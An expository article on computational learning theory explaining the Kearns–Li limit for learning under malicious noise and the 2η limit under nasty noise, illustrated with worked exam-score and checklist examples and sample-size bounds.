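# Learning from Maliciously Corrupted Examples: The Kearns–Li and Nasty Noise Bounds, and Why They Leave Out Incentives

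## Learning from examples, and the ways examples can be corrupted

Learning from maliciously corrupted examples is a problem in computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves what algorithms can and cannot learn from data. An algorithm receives labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or legitimate, and must find the rule behind the labels. An adversary has tampered with some fraction of the examples. The problem is to determine how accurate the learned rule can still be, even if the algorithm has unlimited computing time and examples.

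Valiant introduced the standard model of learning in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which assumed that every example is correct. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985), he allowed errors in the data, including the most damaging kind. Kearns and Li then proved how much of this corruption any algorithm can withstand, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988; full version 1993). In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999), Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced a stronger adversary, one who sees all the data before deciding what to corrupt.

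### Learning when every example is correct

Suppose someone wants to work out the pass mark of an exam and can see only past candidates' scores and whether each candidate passed. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the true pass mark is 50, which the learner does not know. In learning theory, a score is an input, "pass" or "fail" is its label, and the true rule ("pass at 50 or above") is the target. The learner does know that the rule has the form "pass at some mark or above". The set of all rules of this form is the concept class.

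Scores follow a probability distribution, which the learner does not know either. The error of a learned rule is the probability that it mislabels a fresh score from that distribution. If the learner chooses a pass mark of 47, it mislabels candidates who scored between 47 and 50. If scores are spread evenly over the range, the error is 3%.

Valiant's criterion of success is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An algorithm meets it if, for every target in the class, every distribution of inputs, and any ε and δ the user chooses, it has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a rule whose error is at most ε. As Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, the definition allows an error of ε because a learner might have to see every possible input to rule out mistakes on very rare ones. It allows a failure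 probability of δ because the learner might draw a wildly unrepresentative sample. This is called distribution-free learning because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution. In the easier fixed-distribution version, the algorithm only has to succeed for one known distribution.

Suppose a learner picks any pass mark consistent with all n examples. The chosen mark can be too low, with error above ε, only if no example fell in the band of scores just below 50 that has probability ε. A single example misses that band with probability 1 − ε, so all n miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The same holds for the band just above 50. The chance of failure is therefore at most 2e^(−εn), and (1/ε) ln(2/δ) examples are enough to keep it at or below δ. For an error of at most 5% with 98% confidence, 93 examples are enough.

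Richer classes need more examples, roughly in proportion to their VC dimension, d. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the usual measure of richness. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Pass marks have VC dimension 1. A single score of 40 can be a pass or a fail, depending on the mark, but no pass mark passes a 40 and fails a 70. If the rule could instead pass everyone between a lower and an upper mark, the dimension would be 2. A finite VC dimension also separates learnable classes from unlearnable ones. Adversarial corruption changes the accuracy a learner can reach, but *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not change which classes are learnable if computing time is unlimited.

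Picking a rule that fits every example stops working once some examples are wrong. If the data wrongly record a candidate with 85 points as a fail and everyone else's result is correct, there may be no pass mark that fits them all. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, therefore replaced consistency with the weaker goal of choosing the rule in the class that contradicts the fewest examples. This is disagreement minimisation, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it is the baseline for nearly everything that follows.

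### The noise models

"Noise" in this literature covers any corruption of the examples, deliberate or not, and the noise rate η is the fraction affected. The models differ in how much control an adversary has.

Under random label noise, each label flips independently with probability η, the inputs are unchanged, and there is no adversary. Angluin and Laird imagined a reliable process that selects the examples and an unreliable one that classifies them. They illustrate this with a customs officer learning to recognise smugglers from inspections that occasionally miss a stash or find someone else's contraband on an innocent traveller.

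Adversarial label noise also changes only the labels, but an adversary chooses which ones. Under agnostic noise, the adversary fixes a corrupted labelling rule before the sample is drawn. This rule differs from the target with probability at most η, and it determines the label of every example. Under nasty classification noise, the adversary sees the whole clean sample before choosing which labels to flip. According to Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, a learner for either version can be converted into a learner for the other with only a polynomial increase in examples and computing time, even though seeing the sample first seems like a large advantage.

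Valiant introduced the malicious noise model in 1985. With probability η, independently for each example, the adversary may replace the example with any input and any label. Kearns and Li specified that the adversary has unlimited computing power, knows the target, the distribution and the current internal state of the learning algorithm, and may use inputs that never occur naturally. The adversary cannot choose which examples to corrupt and does not know future draws, though Kearns and Li remark that their results still hold even if it does know them. Blanc and colleagues use the name "strong malicious noise" for a version in which the adversary sees the entire sample, and which examples it can corrupt, before replacing any of them.

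Nasty noise also lets the adversary choose which examples to corrupt. In the 2002 journal version of *PAC learning with nasty noise*, the adversary sees all n clean examples and knows the target, the distribution and the learning algorithm. The adversary then removes examples of their choice and replaces them with the same number of arbitrary ones. The only constraint is that the number of replaced examples must follow a binomial distribution with parameters n and η, like the number of heads in n flips of a coin that lands heads with probability η. Some versions fix this number at ηn, which makes little difference in a large sample. Researchers in robust statistics call nearly the same model strong contamination.

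Blanc and colleagues explain the difference between malicious and nasty noise by what the adversary can add and remove. A malicious adversary in effect gets a random clean sample of about (1 − η)n examples and adds ηn bad ones. A nasty adversary also chooses which ηn clean examples to remove, so it can remove the most informative ones.

| Noise model | Who picks the examples to corrupt | What can change | What the adversary knows |
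|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Chance | Label | (no adversary) |
| Agnostic noise | Adversary, before the draw | Label | Target and distribution, but not the sample |
| Nasty classification noise | Adversary, after the draw | Label | Target, distribution, algorithm, whole clean sample |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Input and label | Target, distribution, algorithm's internal state, examples so far |
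| Nasty noise | Adversary, after the draw | Input and label | Target, distribution, algorithm, whole clean sample |

### Ten exam results at a noise rate of 20%

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the true pass mark is 50. The clean sample has fails at 8, 17, 23, 36 and 44 and passes at 53, 61, 72, 85 and 94. Any pass mark above 44 and no higher than 53 fits all ten examples. At a corruption rate of 20%, two of the ten are corrupted on average, so suppose exactly two are. The learner chooses a pass mark that disagrees with as few examples as possible.

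Random label noise might flip the results at 17 and 94. Marks between 44 and 53 would then contradict two examples and every other mark at least three, so the learner would still end up close to the truth.

An agnostic adversary could decide in advance that every score from 10 to 30 will appear as a pass. That band holds 20% of candidates and, in this sample, contains the scores 17 and 23. The true pass mark is inconsistent with those two results. But a pass mark of 10 is also inconsistent with only two, the fails at 36 and 44, so the learner has no reason to prefer either mark. If it picks 10, it mislabels everyone between 10 and 50, which is 40% of candidates. A nasty classification adversary can flip the same two labels without relying on two scores happening to fall in the band.

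Suppose a malicious adversary is given the examples at 17 and 94, again picked by chance. It cannot change the fails at 36 and 44, which are the best evidence against a low pass mark, but it can replace both of its own examples with "25, pass". The true mark then contradicts the two planted results and a mark of 25 contradicts the fails at 36 and 44, so the marks tie as before, but the false mark is wrong for only 25% of candidates. A nasty adversary can choose which examples to replace, so it would replace the fails at 36 and 44 with two passes at 10. A mark of 10 then contradicts the fails at 17 and 23, the true mark contradicts the two planted passes, and the false mark is again wrong for 40% of candidates.

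So the table is not a strict ranking. An adversary who can only flip labels, but chooses which ones, does more harm here than one who can rewrite whole examples, but only those selected at random. The difference remains in larger samples. For learned rules that always give the same answer to the same input, Blanc puts the lowest error an algorithm can guarantee at about η/(1 − η) under malicious noise, and about 2η under nasty noise and both kinds of adversarial label noise. At η = 0.2, these are about 25% and 40%.

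All these percentages compare the learned rule with the true pass mark on new, uncorrupted scores. Kearns and Li explicitly do not ask an algorithm to "fit the noise", meaning to predict what the corrupted source will produce next. After the agnostic adversary's trick, pass marks of 10 and 50 each disagree with 20% of the corrupted labels, but measured against the truth, one has an error of 40% and the other has none.

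Much work on agnostic learning measures error against the corrupted labels because, as Servedio describes that setting, the class may contain no true rule to recover, and the aim is to predict nearly as well as the best rule in the class. Blanc notes that disagreement minimisation achieves an error of about η when measured against the corrupted labels, and 2η when measured against the clean ones. The two figures given for "agnostic noise" differ because they use different definitions of error.

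### Why random errors do so little harm

Random label noise is tolerable at any rate below one half. The argument, from Angluin and Laird, takes a few lines. Consider a rule whose true error is e. It disagrees with a noisy example in two cases: the rule is wrong about the input and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)η. The sum is

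η + e(1 − 2η).

The target has e = 0 and disagrees with a fraction η of the examples. Any rule with an error above ε disagrees with more than η + ε(1 − 2η). As long as η is below one half, a large enough sample reveals this gap of at least ε(1 − 2η) between the target and the bad rules. If 40% of exam results are reported wrongly, the true pass mark disagrees with 40% of the data in the long run, and a mark with a 5% error disagrees with 41%. The gap vanishes when η is one half, because the labels are then fair coin flips.

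Noise increases the number of examples the learner needs. Angluin and Laird proved their bound for finite classes. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends it to any class of VC dimension d, including pass marks on a continuous scale. At a noise rate of 1/2 − Δ, disagreement minimisation needs on the order of d/(εΔ²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. For pass marks with a 5% error and 40% noise, that expression comes to 2,000. This is much more than 93, but the learner can still make the error arbitrarily small by collecting more examples.

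Collecting more examples does not solve the problem when an adversary causes the errors. In the ten exam results, the adversaries made a false pass mark contradict exactly as many examples as the true one. They could do the same with ten million, because the number of examples they can corrupt grows with the sample. Valiant suspected in 1985 that learning under such errors "is only feasible with very low error rates". Kearns and Li proved him right by showing that learning a rule that is 90% accurate requires a malicious noise rate below about 10%.

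## The limit for malicious noise, and the method that reaches it

Kearns and Li proved that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if the malicious noise rate η is less than ε/(1 + ε). At or above that rate, every algorithm fails for some target and some distribution of inputs. The limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%, for an error below 10%, and 1/101 for an error below 1%.

Solving the limit on the noise rate η for ε shows that no algorithm can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). If the adversary corrupts 5% of the examples, this minimum is about 5.3%. As the noise rate approaches one third, the minimum approaches 50%, which a learner could reach by guessing.

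### Two pass marks that produce the same data

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a version of the proof that needs only two rules and two inputs. Suppose 90% of exam candidates score 80 and the other 10% score 45. A distribution-free guarantee has to hold even for an unusual distribution like this one. The pass mark is either 40 or 50. Candidates with 80 pass in both cases, while candidates with 45 pass only if the mark is 40. A learned rule that mislabels 45 has an error of at least 10%, so the learner must label 45 correctly to get below 10%.

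Whenever the adversary gets an example to corrupt, it replaces the example with a 45 that has the wrong label. The learner then receives examples with these probabilities:

| Example | If the pass mark is 40 | If the pass mark is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80, pass | 0.9(1 − η) | 0.9(1 − η) |
| 45, pass | 0.1(1 − η) | η |
| 45, fail | η | 0.1(1 − η) |

The two columns are identical when 0.1(1 − η) = η, which gives η = 1/11. On average, every eleven examples then contain nine passes at 80, one pass at 45 and one fail at 45, whichever mark is the true one.

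Because the data look the same in both cases, the learner has the same probability p of choosing a rule that passes 45. It is right with probability p if the mark is 40, and with probability 1 − p if the mark is 50. These add up to 1, so one of them is at most one half. But PAC learning requires a success probability as close to 1 as the user likes, for every target. With a general ε in place of 0.1, the columns match when ε(1 − η) = η, so η = ε/(1 + ε).

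An adversary with a higher noise rate can produce the same data by leaving some of its examples alone. At η = 20%, it would present a 45 with the false label in five out of every eleven examples it controls and pass on an honest example in the other six. The same noise rate can cause more error under a different distribution. If a quarter of candidates score 45, honest examples with that score make up 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of the data. The adversary can supply equally many 45s with the false label, so the learner risks an error of 25%.

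Even knowing the distribution of scores, the noise rate and the adversary's whole plan would not help the learner, because the two cases would still look the same. The proof does assume that the learned rule gives every candidate who scores 45 the same label. A rule that flips a coin for each such candidate is wrong about only half of them. Randomized rules like this can beat the limit, although Kearns and Li remarked that their results covered them too.

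The argument works for almost any concept class, because it needs only two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another. Diochnos's example is two checklists that are identical except that one has an extra requirement. They agree on an applicant who meets every requirement and disagree on one who lacks only the extra one. Every class with at least three rules contains a suitable pair, because a rule has only one exact opposite. The exception is a class that consists of one rule and its opposite. Every uncorrupted example fits only the right rule, so the learner can choose the rule that fits most of the examples and tolerate any noise rate below one half.

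### Why more data and computing power do not help

Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, explain the impossibility using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. To succeed, an algorithm needs a certain amount of information about which rule is the target, and it can get this only from the examples. If the examples are independent once the target is fixed, m of them carry at most m times as much information as one. At the limit, a single example carries no information about the target, because it has the same distribution whichever rule is the target. Any number of examples therefore carries none, and more computing power cannot help.

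The adversary can achieve this only because it chooses the inputs as well as the labels. Suppose instead that the examples are drawn at random and the adversary can change only the labels of those it controls, which Diochnos calls malicious classification noise. If one candidate in ten scores 45 and η is 1/11, then of every 110 examples, on average one is a 45 that the adversary can mislabel and ten are 45s with the correct label. An adversary that can replace whole examples can turn all ten it controls into mislabelled 45s, which makes the numbers equal. According to Diochnos, disagreement minimisation handles the label-only adversary as easily as random label noise, so it tolerates any rate below one half.

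### The original proof, with separate sources of passes and fails

Kearns and Li used a version of PAC learning, popular at the time, in which the learner draws positive examples, such as passes, from one source and negative examples from another. Each source has its own distribution of inputs, and the learned rule must have an error below ε on both. With probability η, a request to either source returns an input that the adversary chooses.

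This version of the proof uses four inputs. Suppose candidates pass if they score between a lower and an upper mark, and that the target is either "30 to 60" or "50 to 80". A score of 55 passes under both rules and a score of 90 fails under both. A 40 passes only under "30 to 60", and a 70 passes only under "50 to 80". For ε = 0.1, Kearns and Li's construction works as follows:

| | If the target is "30 to 60" | If the target is "50 to 80" |
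|---|---|---|
| Genuine passes | 55 (90%) and 40 (10%) | 55 (90%) and 70 (10%) |
| Genuine fails | 90 (90%) and 70 (10%) | 90 (90%) and 40 (10%) |
| What the adversary adds to the passes | 70 | 40 |
| What the adversary adds to the fails | 40 | 70 |

At η = 1/11, under either target, eleven requests for passes return on average nine 55s, one 40 and one 70, and eleven requests for fails return on average nine 90s, one 40 and one 70. The learner therefore cannot determine whether 40 or 70 really passes, and a mistake about either score gives it an error of 10% on one of the sources.

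Kearns and Li called this technique the method of induced distributions. The true distribution and the adversary's interference together induce the distribution the learner sees. To show that no algorithm can tolerate a given noise rate, a theorist looks for two or more targets, each of which would be a bad answer if another were the true target, and designs an adversary for each so that all the induced distributions are identical.

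The four-input proof requires slightly more of the concept class than the two-input one. Simple pass marks qualify for Diochnos's version but not for the four-input proof, which needs a score that passes only under the higher of two marks. No such score exists, because anyone who passes at a mark of 50 also passes at 40.

### Learners that see only positive examples

Some algorithms learn from positive examples alone, which is useful when negative examples are rare but the learned rule still has to classify them correctly. Kearns and Li showed that these algorithms tolerate far less noise. One of their cases is the class of monomials, which are rules that accept an input if certain yes-or-no attributes have the required values.

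Suppose a visa form has 20 yes-or-no items and exactly one of them is compulsory. The learner knows this and tries to identify the compulsory item from a file of approved applications. Of the genuine approvals, 90% have all 20 items. The other 10% each lack one optional item, and each of the 19 is missing equally often. Every genuine rejection lacks only the compulsory item. Whenever the adversary can corrupt an example, it puts an application that lacks the compulsory item among the approvals.

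At a noise rate of 1/191, every 191 approved applications include on average 171 complete ones, 19 genuine incomplete ones (one for each optional item) and one that the adversary planted. Each of the 20 items is missing from one application in 191, so the learner cannot tell which item is compulsory. If it rejects every incomplete application, it is wrong about 10% of genuine approvals. To get below 10%, it has to accept applications missing some particular item. If that item is the compulsory one, the learner accepts every application that it ought to reject.

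With t items, the same construction shows that the tolerable noise rate is below ε/(t − 1), or ε/(n − 1) for monomials over n attributes. Kearns and Li note that any class of VC dimension d contains a suitable family of d rules, which gives a limit of ε/(d − 1). In the visa example the limit is about 0.5%, compared with 9.1% for a learner that sees both kinds of examples. Valiant's 1985 algorithm for monomials uses only positive examples and tolerates a rate proportional to ε/n, so the limit for monomials is correct up to a constant factor.

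The theorem's one restriction is that the allowed failure probability δ must be small, at most about 1/t. In the visa example, a learner could pick one kind of incomplete application at random, accept it and reject the other 19. Its error on genuine approvals would be 18/19 of 10%, or about 9.5%, and it would choose the wrong kind only one time in 20. Kearns and Li point out this trick and leave open whether a different proof could remove the restriction. However, the trick only just gets the error below the 10% target. To get below 5% at the same noise rate, the learner would have to accept at least ten of the 20 kinds. If each item were equally likely to be the compulsory one, the wrong kind would be among them at least half of the time.

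When a learner sees only approvals, random errors can do as much harm as an adversary. All genuine rejections in the example lack the compulsory item, so a clerk who occasionally files a random rejection among the approvals produces the same data as the adversary. Kearns and Li conclude that the limit of ε/(n − 1) also applies to random label noise for such a learner, whereas learners that see both kinds of examples can tolerate random label noise at any rate below one half. Rejections help so much here because nearly all of them lack the same item, so a learner could identify the compulsory item from just a few.

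### Disagreement minimisation reaches the limit

For learners that see both positive and negative examples, disagreement minimisation gets arbitrarily close to the error floor of η/(1 − η), given enough data. The proof compares how many examples the target contradicts with how many a bad rule contradicts.

Among m examples at noise rate η, about ηm are corrupted. The target agrees with all the others, so it contradicts at most about ηm examples. A rule with error e mislabels a fraction e of the roughly (1 − η)m uncorrupted examples, so it contradicts about (1 − η)em examples even if the adversary makes every corrupted example agree with it. The learner can prefer this rule to the target only if (1 − η)e is at most η, which means that e is at most η/(1 − η).

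Suppose η is 5% and the learner has 10,000 examples. The target contradicts at most about 500 of them. A rule with a 10% error contradicts at least 10% of the 9,500 uncorrupted examples, which is 950, so the learner will not choose it. The two counts are equal for a rule with a 5.3% error, since 5.3% of 9,500 is about 500. If η is 1/11 and the learner has 11,000 examples, the target contradicts up to 1,000, and a rule with a 10% error contradicts at least 10% of the 10,000 uncorrupted examples, which is also 1,000. This is the tie that the adversary created with the false 45s.

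The counts are averages, so the sample must be large enough that chance deviations do not reverse the order for any rule in the class. If the pass mark is a whole number from 0 to 100, there are 101 rules. At η = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on chance deviations, shows that about 8,400 examples are enough to rule out, with 98% confidence, every mark with an error of 10% or more. For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces the number of rules. The learner can carry out the method without knowing η, but it needs an upper bound on η to know how many examples to collect.

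The argument also requires the examples that the adversary corrupts to be chosen at random. The uncorrupted examples are then a random sample from the true distribution, so a rule with an error of 10% mislabels about 10% of them.

Kearns and Li themselves proved a weaker positive result. They assumed that η is below ε/4 and asked the learner for any rule that contradicts at most a fraction ε/2 of the examples. The target contradicts less than ε/4 on average, so it normally qualifies. A rule with error ε or more contradicts at least (1 − η)ε on average, which is more than 3ε/4, so it normally fails. For ε = 10%, the target contradicts less than 2.5% of the examples on average and the bad rules more than 7.5%, while the threshold is 5%. These gaps are wide, so the learner does not need many examples. For a class of N rules, their formula gives (24/ε)(ln N + ln(2/δ)) examples from each source,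 or about 2,200 for the 101 pass marks. The learner also does not have to find the rule with the fewest disagreements, a search that can take a very long time.

For an error below 10%, this result covers noise rates up to 2.5%, while their impossibility theorem applies from 9.1%. Together they show that the tolerable noise rate is proportional to ε, but they leave a gap of nearly a factor of four. Later papers often credit Kearns and Li with the exact figure. Blanc, for instance, cites them for the statement that disagreement minimisation achieves an error of about η/(1 − η). The count of disagreements shows that this is true, but Kearns and Li's own theorem on nearly consistent rules covers noise rates only up to ε/4.

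Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999) studied the remaining range up to the limit in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*. They worked out how many examples learning takes as the noise rate's distance from the limit, Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − η, shrinks. They also gave efficient algorithms that work close to the limit for two classes: all subsets of d elements, and unions of at most d intervals.

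### How many examples it takes close to the limit

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, any learner that outputs a deterministic rule needs at least on the order of

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples, where d is the VC dimension. This was the first substantial lower bound on sample size for malicious noise. Their two algorithms need about the same number, so no larger lower bound can hold for every class.

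The exam with scores of 80 and 45 shows where the term ε/Δ² comes from. Below the limit, correct 45s slightly outnumber false ones, and the learner has to detect this. At a noise rate of 9%, every 1,000 examples contain on average 91 correct 45s and 90 false ones. In general, the gap between the two proportions is Δ(1 + ε). Over m examples, the correct 45s lead by about Δm on average, but this lead fluctuates by about √(εm). The average lead exceeds the fluctuations only when m is above about ε/Δ².

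Gentile and Helmbold made this part of the bound more precise by including the failure probability δ. They show that even a learner choosing between these two rules needs at least

η(1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ) / (Δ²(1 + ε)²)

examples. For an error below 10% with 98% confidence, their formula gives:

| Noise rate | Correct 45s per 1,000 examples | False 45s per 1,000 examples | Examples needed, at least |
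|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 50 | about 90 |
| 8% | 92 | 80 | about 2,100 |
| 9% | 91 | 90 | about 336,000 |

At a noise rate of 9.09%, just below the theoretical limit of 1/11, the minimum number of examples is over 3 billion. The tolerable noise rate in practice is therefore somewhat lower than the limit, but the difference is small. In this simple problem, a learner with a few thousand examples can already cope with 8% noise.

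The term d/Δ matters for richer classes. At a noise rate of 9%, the error floor is 0.09/0.91, about 9.89%. Suppose the adversary uses all its corrupted examples on one input with that probability, so the learner can only guess its label. If the guess is wrong, the learner can be wrong on only about another 0.11% of cases and still keep its error below 10%. Suppose there are also d rare inputs with unrelated labels, which together make up 1% of cases. The learner has to see most of them to learn their labels. This is a problem even when their combined probability is only a few times Δ, so the number of examples the learner needs grows like d/Δ.

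Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that disagreement minimisation needs more examples than the general lower bound, on the order of dε/Δ² close to the limit. For ε = 10%, η = 9% and d = 100, that is about 12 million examples, compared with about 230,000 for the lower bound, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, an earlier version of the work, adds that for any class of large enough VC dimension, there are distributions on which another algorithm does better.

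The weakness comes from chance variation in the sample. Suppose there are 200 rare inputs with unrelated labels, each with a probability of 0.1%, and all other inputs are easy. A rule that is wrong on 100 of the rare inputs has an error of 10%. With 10,000 examples and a noise rate of 9%, each rare input appears with its correct label about nine times on average. To make the learner choose the wrong label for an input, the adversary has to plant more false labels than correct ones. For 100 inputs that appear an average number of times, this would take about 1,010 false labels (910 to match the correct ones and one more for each input), but the adversary has only about 900.

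Some inputs appear nine times on average, but by chance many of them appear just five or six times and others appear 12 or 13 times. The 100 rarest in the sample have about 6.7 correct labels each. An adversary who sees the whole sample can target those 100, and needs only about 770 false labels to outnumber the correct ones on every one of them. Disagreement minimisation then returns a rule with an error of at least 10%, even though the noise rate is below the limit. Gentile and Helmbold remark that the adversary's ability to see future examples seems to matter only for bounds on particular methods such as this one.

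In a larger sample, the number of times each input appears varies less relative to the average, so the adversary saves proportionally fewer labels. In this example, the savings make up for the shortfall until the sample reaches almost 6 million examples. The problem also disappears at lower noise rates. When η is well below the limit, Δ is about as large as ε, and both ε/Δ² + d/Δ and dε/Δ² are roughly d/ε, which is about the number of examples a learner needs when every example is correct.

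## When the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt

Under malicious noise, the adversary can corrupt only randomly selected examples. Bshouty and colleagues let the adversary choose which examples to corrupt, and proved that no algorithm can then guarantee an error below 2η, where η is the noise rate. At a noise rate of 10%, this limit is 20%, compared with about 11% under malicious noise.

Suppose a learner asks for 1,000 exam results and the noise rate is 10%. The adversary draws 1,000 candidates at random, labels them correctly and inspects the results. It then replaces about 100 results of its choice with invented ones.

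The exact number of corrupted results is binomial, so it almost always lies between 70 and 130. Blanc and colleagues point out that this restricts only how often each number comes up overall. The adversary may still choose the number based on the sample, for instance by corrupting more results when the sample contains more of the ones it wants to target.

### What the power to remove examples adds

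*Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) points out that a malicious adversary cannot remove good examples. The adversary does overwrite some, but chance determines which ones, so the remaining good examples are still a fair sample of the population.

Suppose 10% of candidates score 45, everyone else scores 80, and the pass mark is either 40 or 50. At a noise rate of 10%, a nasty adversary can replace every 45 in a sample of 1,000 with "80, pass". The model permits this because the number of 45s is binomial with an average of 10% of the sample. The learner then receives 1,000 passes at 80 and cannot tell whether 45 is a pass. If it guesses wrong, it mislabels 10% of candidates. Looking for contradictions would not help, because every result in the data agrees with the true pass mark.

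A malicious adversary with the same noise rate can replace only about ten of the 100 results at 45. The other 90 or so reach the learner, and the adversary can only try to outnumber them, which takes at least one false result at 45 for each genuine one.

A nasty adversary does even more damage when it removes a correct example and adds a false one at the same score. Relabeling a 45 does both, so it shrinks the correct label's lead by two, while planting a false 45 shrinks it by only one. With 100 corruptions, a nasty adversary can therefore cancel a lead of 200, while a malicious adversary can cancel a lead of 100.

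Choosing which examples to corrupt matters more than seeing the whole sample. Even if a malicious adversary saw every example in advance, the uncorrupted examples would still be a random sample, so the limit would stay at η/(1 − η).

### Why no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 2η

The proof uses the same two pass marks, 40 and 50, but now 20% of candidates score 45 and 80% score 80. For each 45 in the sample, the adversary flips a coin and changes the label on heads. Each example has a 20% chance of being a 45, so the adversary corrupts it with probability 10%, independently of the others. The number of corrupted examples therefore follows the required binomial distribution.

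Half of the candidates who scored 45 now appear as passes and half as fails, whichever pass mark is the true one. The learner can only guess the mark, as under malicious noise, but a wrong guess now misclassifies 20% of candidates.

The worst case for malicious noise at the same rate looks identical to the learner:

| Per 1,000 examples, on average | Malicious noise, η = 10% | Nasty noise, η = 10% |
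|---|---|---|
| 45s in the clean sample | 111 | 200 |
| Correct 45s that the learner sees | 100 | 100 |
| False 45s that the learner sees | 100 | 100 |
| Passes at 80 that the learner sees | 800 | 800 |
| Candidates mislabelled after a wrong guess | 11.1% | 20% |

In both columns, the learner sees 100 correct and 100 false labels for a score of 45, but the true number of candidates with that score differs. The malicious adversary raised the number of 45s from 111 to 200, while the nasty adversary left it at its true value of 200.

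For a general noise rate η, the disputed input has probability 2η and the adversary relabels half of its copies. *Contrastive Learning with Nasty Noise* (Zhao, 2025) writes out the proof for systems that learn from comparisons, such as "this photo resembles the second more than the third". The argument applies to any class with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, which is the same mild condition as for malicious noise.

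A learner can therefore guarantee an error below 10% only if the nasty noise rate is below 5%, compared with 9.1% for malicious noise. The limit reaches 50%, which is no better than guessing, at a nasty noise rate of one quarter, compared with one third for malicious noise.

Blanc describes the proof in terms of distances between rules. The two pass marks disagree on 20% of candidates. A rule that flips a coin for each candidate who scores 45 is halfway between them, disagreeing with each mark on only 10%. An adversary that can change 10% of the data can therefore start with data from either mark and turn it into exactly the data the halfway rule would have produced. A learner could output the halfway rule and be wrong about only 10% of candidates, so the limit of 2η applies only to deterministic rules.

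### Disagreement minimisation reaches the limit again

The rule in the class that contradicts the fewest examples has error at most 2η, plus a small excess that shrinks as the sample grows. This follows from comparing the learned rule with the clean sample, which the learner never sees.

Suppose the adversary corrupts 1,000 of 10,000 examples. The target can disagree only with those 1,000, so the rule with the fewest disagreements has at most 1,000. In the worst case, all of its disagreements are with genuine examples, so it is wrong about 1,000 of the 9,000 that remain. It may also be wrong about all 1,000 examples that the adversary removed, which makes 2,000 mistakes on the original 10,000. Because the original examples were a random sample, the rule's error on new candidates would then be about 20%.

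Under malicious noise, chance determines which examples remain uncorrupted, so the removed examples don't need to be counted. They must be counted under nasty noise, because the adversary can choose to leave examples that make a bad rule look good.

Chance can push the error above 20% in two ways. The adversary may get to corrupt more than 1,000 examples, and a rule may make fewer mistakes on the clean sample than it does in the population. Let Δ now stand for the excess the user will accept, ε − 2η. Zhao splits Δ equally between the two risks. In a large enough sample, the adversary almost certainly corrupts a fraction of at most η + Δ/4, which limits the learned rule's error rate on the clean sample to 2η + Δ/2. The remaining Δ/2 covers the difference between the rule's error rates on the clean sample and in the population.

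For the 101 whole-number pass marks and a noise rate of 10%, this method gives a sample size of about 15,000 for an error of at most 25% with 98% confidence. For an error of at most 21%, the sample size rises to about 370,000.

### How many examples the last few percent cost

Bshouty and colleagues proved that any class of finite VC dimension d is learnable to any error above 2η, from a number of examples that is polynomial in 1/Δ and the usual parameters. Zhao gives a sufficient number on the order of

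(d + ln(1/δ))/Δ²

and shows that every algorithm with a deterministic output needs at least on the order of

η/Δ² + d/Δ.

These two terms arise for the same reasons as their counterparts under malicious noise. The first arises because correct labels only slightly outnumber false ones. If 20.5% of candidates score 45 and the noise rate is 10%, every 1,000 examples contain on average 105 correctly labeled 45s and 100 falsely labeled ones. Zhao's proof shows that fewer than 17η(1 − η)/(37Δ²) examples, here about 1,650, are not enough to achieve an error below 20.5% with 99.8% confidence.

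The second comes from rare inputs with unrelated labels. In Zhao's construction, d − 2 such inputs have a total probability of 8Δ, and a learner with fewer than about d/(32Δ) examples will probably miss at least half of these inputs.

With d = 100, a noise rate of 5% and an excess of 0.4%, the lower bound is about 28,000 examples and the upper bound is about 6 million, ignoring constants. Part of the gap arises because the upper bound treats every rule's sample error as if it fluctuated as much as a fair coin, although a rule that is wrong about 10% of the time fluctuates less. Blanc uses a sharper estimate that accounts for this for his own algorithms. Applied to disagreement minimisation, it reduces the requirement to dη/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, as long as Δ is no larger than η. In this example, that is about 310,000 examples.

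### When the search is fast

None of these figures takes computing time into account. Bshouty and colleagues warn that their general method may be inefficient, but they show that "a fairly wide family of concept classes" is efficiently learnable under nasty noise.

The guarantee above holds for whichever rule has the fewest disagreements, however the learner finds it. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding that rule is therefore enough to make the class efficiently learnable to any error above 2η.

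Pass marks meet this condition easily. They can label n results in at most n + 1 different ways. A program can sort the scores and raise the mark past one result at a time, updating the number of disagreements at each step. If candidates have to score between a lower and an upper mark, there are roughly n²/2 labelings, which is still manageable.

More generally, a class of VC dimension d can label n inputs in at most about n^d ways. When d is fixed and a program can list these labellings with a matching rule for each, it can check them all in polynomial time.

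Checklists with many items are harder to learn. If each of 20 items is either compulsory or optional, there are about a million possible checklists, and with 60 items there are more than 10¹⁸. The sample bound grows only in proportion to the number of items, so a learner may have plenty of data and still be unable to search through every possible checklist.

### Changing only the labels does as much harm

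The adversary in the proof of the 2η limit changes the labels of some examples with a score of 45 but never alters a score, so the limit also holds under nasty classification noise. Disagreement minimisation reaches 2η even against the full nasty adversary, so the power to alter inputs does not raise the limit.

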